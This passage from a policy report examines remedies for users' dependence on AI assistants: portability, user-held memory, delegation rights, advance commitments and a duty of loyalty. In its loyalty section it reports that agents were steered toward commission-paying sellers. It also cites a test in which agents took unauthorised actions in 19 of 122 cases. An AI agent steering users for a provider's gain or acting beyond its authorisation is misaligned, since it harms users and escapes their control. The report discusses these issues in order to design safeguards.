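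The Center for Democracy & Technology released a tool called Selective Memory in 2026 to reduce this risk. It runs on the user's computer, reads an export from ChatGPT or Claude, and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and the tool produces an edited file for the new assistant.

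The tool finds these conversations with simple keyword and pattern rules, so it could miss one in which Ruth described her marriage without using any of the expected words. The rules would also need extending to cover religion and ethnicity, which may be the most dangerous subjects in some countries. Users currently have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, which few people with a year of chats will do. The center describes the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to build something similar.

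Choosing what to send does not help if the recipient is careless or dishonest. The Data Transfer Initiative runs a registry for vetting companies before they receive data directly from another service. It checks how securely they store the data and whether they have told users what they will do with it. The Initiative contrasts this vetting with OpenClaw, an AI agent to which people have given their local files and passwords. A tool from the company Fabric turns exported chats into background information for an agent on the user's own machine, so the agent doesn't need access to the original accounts.

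Vetting could become an obstacle, because a large provider might cite security to refuse transfers to a small competitor. A registry run by a neutral body with published criteria would make that harder. Providers should also have to accept the body's decisions, or they could still turn away a company that had passed.

Moving data also creates more copies of it. Under the GDPR, the old provider does not have to delete data just because a user exports it, so after two moves three companies could hold the story of Ruth's divorce. Once she has checked that the new assistant has what she needs, she can ask each former provider to erase its copy. But as Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues point out, users have no way to prove that a company has deleted their memory data.

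## Remedies that change who controls the data and the agent

Data portability gives Ruth a copy of her file, but her provider keeps the original and continues to add to it. Other proposals would change who holds the file, who may act in her accounts, what the provider can do later, or whose interests the provider must serve. Most of them need either the agreement of a company that would lose by them or a law that compels it.

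### Memory that the user keeps and lends out

Ruth could keep the main copy of her file herself, or with a company of her choice, and give whichever assistant she was using access to parts of it. Fenwick and colleagues call this a human-centric approach. Data from many services goes into one personal store, which is private by default and separate from the applications that use it. This addresses the first step of hold-up, because what Ruth teaches one assistant keeps its value when she moves to another.

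The Global Memory Workshop describes how such a store could work. With Ruth's permission, software picks out facts from her conversations and records where each came from. It then merges duplicates, updates old facts, and separates what she said from what a model inferred. When an assistant requests information, the store checks what she has allowed and releases only what the task requires. If she wanted a reminder sent to a late payer, the assistant would get that client's invoices and her preferred tone, but nothing about her divorce. A log would show her which assistants had read which facts.

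In the workshop's example, a pupil called Alice moves from one maths app to another. She lets the new app read her record of what she has mastered, so it can tailor its lessons from the first day, and it adds her later progress to the same record. Ruth's store would likewise need every assistant to write to it as well as read from it, because otherwise it would soon be out of date.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* sets rules for connecting assistants to such stores. A server gives the assistant three tools, which describe the kinds of preference in the store, search the preferences and update them. Neither the assistant nor the store depends on how the other works internally. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that lets users limit what each assistant can see and withdraw access later. The lab is still working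 towards a full reference version.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose in *Protocols and Power* that assistants use the Model Context Protocol to make their memory of a user available to rival assistants. The user could keep memories in one central hub, leave them with each assistant and synchronise them, or keep the most sensitive ones on their own device.

A personal store could also hold data that no single provider has. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 people who had downloaded their own data from several companies. An AI agent tried to pick out each person's Amazon purchases over the next three months from a list that included 40 decoys. It put at least one real purchase in its top five 86.6% of the time using Amazon data alone, and 90% of the time with Google data added.

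The gain was larger for YouTube videos. Participants wanted to watch 53.3% of the suggested videos when the agent had only their YouTube history, and 61.6% when it also had their Google, Amazon and Twitter data. For suggestions meant to go beyond their usual viewing, the figure rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. Participants didn't know which data each suggestion was based on. But the sample was only 15 people, and recommending videos is very different from doing someone's bookkeeping.

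### Objections to user-held memory

Most earlier personal data stores failed to catch on. According to the Global Memory Workshop, running one's own store was a chore, few services supported it, and users had to keep feeding data in. Wang and colleagues accept that most people won't download and combine their data for an uncertain benefit, but they expect better tools to solve this, as tools did for copying photos between devices. Language models should help, since people can now state or correct a preference in ordinary words.

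The store also has to be cheap. If it preserved 60% of the benefit of Ruth's file, it would save her at most $2.50 a month in overcharges. At $3 a month, it wouldn't be worth buying unless it also made it easier for her to use several assistants at once.

A bigger obstacle is that the leading providers would have to take part. Moure and colleagues write that AI companies "currently have every reason to hoard user context". In August 2025, OpenAI didn't let outside developers read a user's ChatGPT memories even if the user agreed. The import tools of 2026 show that challengers will import a new user's history, so providers are mainly reluctant to let history out. Moure and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could treat a refusal to open memory as illegal tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

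Common standards are also at an early stage. *AI Agent Memory Interop* is a community group that may publish specifications. W3C, the main standards body for the web, hosts the group but doesn't necessarily share its views. Participants at the Stanford workshop wanted open standards to come first, with academics and civil society involved, because established companies have little incentive to agree on them.

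Keeping everything in one store also creates a security risk, because a thief who broke in would get all of it. The Model Context Protocol includes a way to check what a program may do, but Moure and colleagues note that using it is optional. An assistant can also keep a copy of what it reads. Ruth can withdraw its access, but that doesn't erase what it has already read. After a year, her provider might have most of the file, so user-held memory protects her ability to leave much better than it protects her privacy.

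The company that runs the store could itself gain power over users. Wang and colleagues consider the objection that one AI provider would see a person's whole digital life, whereas each company now sees only part of it. They reply that models will increasingly run on people's own devices, and that special hardware can stop the operator from reading the data in larger jobs. Neither is normal practice yet. Most memory systems still send personal data to outside models for summarising, according to the Global Memory Workshop, which warns that switching will become harder if a few model providers end up running the memory layer. New America similarly warns that the Model Context Protocol concentrates control over how agents connect.

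How much the host could exploit Ruth depends on how easily she could move to another host. If moving cost her $6, the host could overcharge her by at most 50 cents a month over a year. If the host kept her file in a format that only it could read, she would be locked in again, with more of her personal data in one place.

### The right to send an agent

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a user may have an AI agent do online tasks that she could do by hand. For example, Ruth might want an agent to work in her online accounting service, which bans automated access unless the agent's provider pays a large fee. Or she might want a rival provider's agent to collect her history from her old assistant, whose terms forbid this.

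They define a delegation right as a user's right to have an automated agent use their account on their behalf. The user can withdraw the agent's permission at any time. The agent acts in the user's name and can do no more than the user could. The right doesn't allow the agent to get around security systems or demand a special interface. It also differs from data portability, since a company could let users export all their data and still ban agents from their accounts.

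In Zhang and Xu's model, the user sets up ways of working, the agent's provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform invests in things like security. They then bargain over the value they have created. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the three could join. For the user, this comes to

(2V + UA + UP − 2AP) ÷ 6

where V is the value when all three cooperate. UA is what the user and the agent's provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation, UP is what the user and the platform could achieve without the agent, and AP is what the agent's provider and the platform could achieve without the user's own preparation.

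Suppose V is $60 a month, UP is $24 and AP is $12. If the accounting service can ban the agent, UA is zero. If Ruth has a right to use the agent, the agent can still do some work through the ordinary website, so suppose UA is $12.

| Monthly share | Platform can ban the agent | Ruth has a right to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $20 | $22 |
| Agent's provider | $14 | $16 |
| Platform | $26 | $22 |

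The three cooperate in both cases and create the same $60, so Ruth and the agent's provider never use their fallback. The fallback still moves $4 a month away from the platform, because it weakens the platform's threat to walk away. A delegation right therefore blocks hold-up at the bargaining stage, after the user has invested. Users and agent providers who expect a larger share will also invest more beforehand.

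But if users have complete control, their agents can overload websites, weaken the sites' defences against fraud, or expose other people's information. In the model, the agent's provider gets only a third of the benefit from reducing these risks, so it does too little about them. The risk varies with the account, since an agent that compares prices in a shop mostly affects its user, while one that reads Ruth's messages also reads what her clients wrote.

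Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation. A platform would have to admit an agent that met a published standard but could refuse one that didn't. The standard would cover proof of the user's permission, reliable logs, limits on traffic, and deletion of credentials or data once the user withdrew permission. Certification would apply to particular tasks, so an agent certified to compare products wouldn't automatically be allowed to pay for them.

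They illustrate the three arrangements with a simulation:

| Who decides | Investment by the agent's provider | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certification standard | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose the inputs behind these numbers to illustrate how the model works and didn't estimate them from any market. The published figures also aren't fully consistent. The paper's formula gives an output of about 16.8 for the ideal investments, but its results table lists 12.39. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, since certification did better than both alternatives in 13 of 14 variations.

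Even so, giving the user the right to delegate recovers only two percentage points of the loss. Most of the improvement comes from the standard, which makes the agent's provider invest almost twice as much. The best standard in the simulation requires more than that provider would do for its own benefit, so Zhang and Xu think it might need subsidies or relief from liability. Small companies might not be able to afford certification.

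Platforms would lose bargaining power under this arrangement, so a law would probably have to require it. It also needs someone to certify agents. A platform knows its own systems best but may want to keep out agents that compete with its products, while a government agency may be too slow. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public supervision when the platform and the agent compete.

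A delegation right does not reduce Ruth's dependence on the agent's provider, and may even increase it, because an agent that can access all her accounts will be more useful to her and learn more about her.

### Promises made before the user invests

A provider could also bind itself in advance not to change its terms, and it needs nobody else's agreement to do so. To be useful to Ruth, the promise would have to cover message limits as well as price, and perhaps the quality of the model, which is much harder to specify.

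Providers can more easily promise advance notice of changes. Suppose Ruth had two months' warning and used that time to teach a rival assistant while still relying on her old one. She would avoid the first two months of poorer service, a loss of $35 ($20 and then $15). But a second subscription would cost her $40, so she would gain only if the rival had a good enough free plan. Notice is worth more when a service is closing, because she has to leave anyway and needs time to export her file. It would also help people who are attached to a model that the provider plans to withdraw.

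A promise to delete Ruth's data when she leaves would protect her once the provider no longer has her business to lose. But she couldn't check that the provider had deleted it, and the sale of Character.AI showed that a company's assurances about data may not bind its buyer. It is safer for the provider not to store sensitive material at all. Moure and colleagues propose that assistants keep no long-term memory of conversations about health, money or personal crises unless the user asks them to. They would also bar companies from using intimate conversations for advertising. The drawback is that Ruth would have to explain her divorce again each time she wanted advice about it.

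A provider can also promise to let people take their work with them when they leave. Xie's model of developers who build AI agents on a platform shows when this promise benefits the platform. Before the developers invest, the platform announces how much of their record, such as their workflows and history of completed tasks, they may take elsewhere. A second platform decides how much of that record to accept.

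In Xie's numerical example, a developer keeps 0.8 for each unit of investment if nothing is portable and 2.8 if everything is. It invests a quarter of that, so investment ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. The platform earns most when 42% is portable. The developer then keeps 1.64 and invests 0.41, about twice as much as with no portability. Beyond that point, the platform would lose more by leaving money with developers and helping its rivals than it would gain from further investment. More portability would be better for society in this example, though Xie shows that less could be better if moving caused enough duplicated work or security problems.

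The platform could protect developers equally well by promising low fees. Such a promise can be a burden if the platform's expenses may rise or it may need to drop an unsafe agent. Portability leaves the platform free to change its terms, but it can leak information to rivals. The least burdensome combination uses each method up to the point where a little more protection would be equally burdensome with either. For Ruth, the privacy of her file is a reason to rely more on a promise about fees, but the unpredictable cost of running AI is a reason to rely more on portability.

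Data portability is worthless if no other service accepts the exported data. Suppose two platforms must each spend $1 million to join a transfer system, and each gains $3 million if both join but nothing if only one does. Neither will go first, although together they would be $4 million better off if both joined. They could solve this by each agreeing to join if the other does. Claude and Gemini already accept imported memories without such an agreement, which partly solves the problem for AI assistants.

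A provider has less reason to make this offer to Ruth than to a developer. A developer's payment agent, for example, makes other agents on the platform more useful, because those that could only recommend a purchase can now complete one. Ruth's teaching, by contrast, mostly improves her own service. A developer's right to leave also wouldn't necessarily cover Ruth's data, because Xie allows for users' memories to stay behind unless the users consent to their transfer.

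### A duty of loyalty

The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer, to put a client's interests ahead of their own. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes a similar duty for companies that develop or deploy AI agents. Ruth would depend on her provider just as much, but the law would forbid it from exploiting that dependence in certain ways.

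The proposal would place four obligations on companies. They would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence an agent's choices, such as a referral fee. They couldn't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harmed the users' interests. They could use what an agent learned only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else. They would also need the user's approval before an agent took some high-stakes actions.

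Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because users rarely see the options an agent rejected. Suppose Ruth's agent books a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission. She won't learn from a notice about commissions that a cheaper and better-reviewed hotel was available.

The duty would fall on the companies, not the AI agent, which has no assets. Courts probably wouldn't create it, because under the existing law of agency the person giving instructions should have direct control over whoever acts for them, and Ruth doesn't control her provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to pass a law, starting with fields such as health care and finance that already have fiduciary duties. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner circulated a draft called the AI AGENT Act, which would make agent providers register with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid agents to benefit themselves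 at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

The main objection is that loyalty is hard to verify. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves describe breaches as "by design invisible to the user". The loss to each person is also usually small. In the earlier example, steering cost Ruth $4 a month, or $48 a year, which isn't worth a lawsuit even if she finds out. But a provider that did this to a million users would cost them $48 million a year. If it kept all of that and had a one in ten chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $480 million to deter it.

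A regulator could test for steering without reading anyone's conversations. It could give an agent the same shopping list many times, change which sellers paid a commission, and see whether the agent favored the ones that paid. That should work for hotels and groceries, where prices are easy to compare. It would be much harder to tell whether an assistant had given Ruth disloyal advice about her business.

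The rule on using data may be easier to enforce. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI providers. An investigator would then only need to show that the provider used the data for another purpose, not that the use harmed Ruth.

Better records would help too. An agent often logs in with its user's credentials, so a bank can't tell whether it is dealing with Ruth or her agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry short-lived credentials that identify the user, the company controlling the agent and the task. They would also require companies to report incidents in which an agent caused financial damage or seriously departed from its instructions.

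Even a company that is loyal to its users can't guarantee that its agent will act in their interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report from August 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. A legal duty could at least make the company pay for the damage.

The duty also would not solve some of Ruth's problems. It covers only what an agent does on a user's behalf, so a provider could still raise its prices, just as a lawyer with a duty of loyalty can raise their fees. Someone who talks to an AI companion for company hasn't delegated a task, so the provider could probably still change the companion's personality overnight. Providers that lost income from commissions or advertising might charge more, or offer less to people who pay nothing.

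Loyalty also doesn't stop a court from demanding Ruth's conversations. The Global Memory Workshop suggests something closer to the privilege that protects what clients tell their lawyers. Depending on how legislators wrote it, such a privilege might keep her chats about the divorce away from her husband's lawyer, but it could also hide evidence that a court needs.

### How the remedies compare

The table sets the four remedies beside data portability. Its entries assume that companies comply, except where they say otherwise.

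| Harm | Data portability | User-held memory | Delegation rights | Advance commitments | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or tighter limits | Lowers the maximum overcharge | Lowers it further if assistants keep the store up to date | Weakens a platform's threat to ban agents | Prevent them while the terms last | Little effect |
| Loss of memory | Saves what the export contains | Saves what is in the store | An agent can collect what the user can see | Notice gives time to export | Little effect |
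| Attachment | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Notice or continued access to the old version | Little effect on companions |
| Exposure of secrets | Can increase it | Depends on the host | Can increase it, though certification helps | Deletion on exit, if the provider keeps its word | Limits use, but not court orders |
| Steering | Little effect | Little effect | The user can choose an independent agent | Only if the promise covers it | Forbids it, if regulators can detect it |
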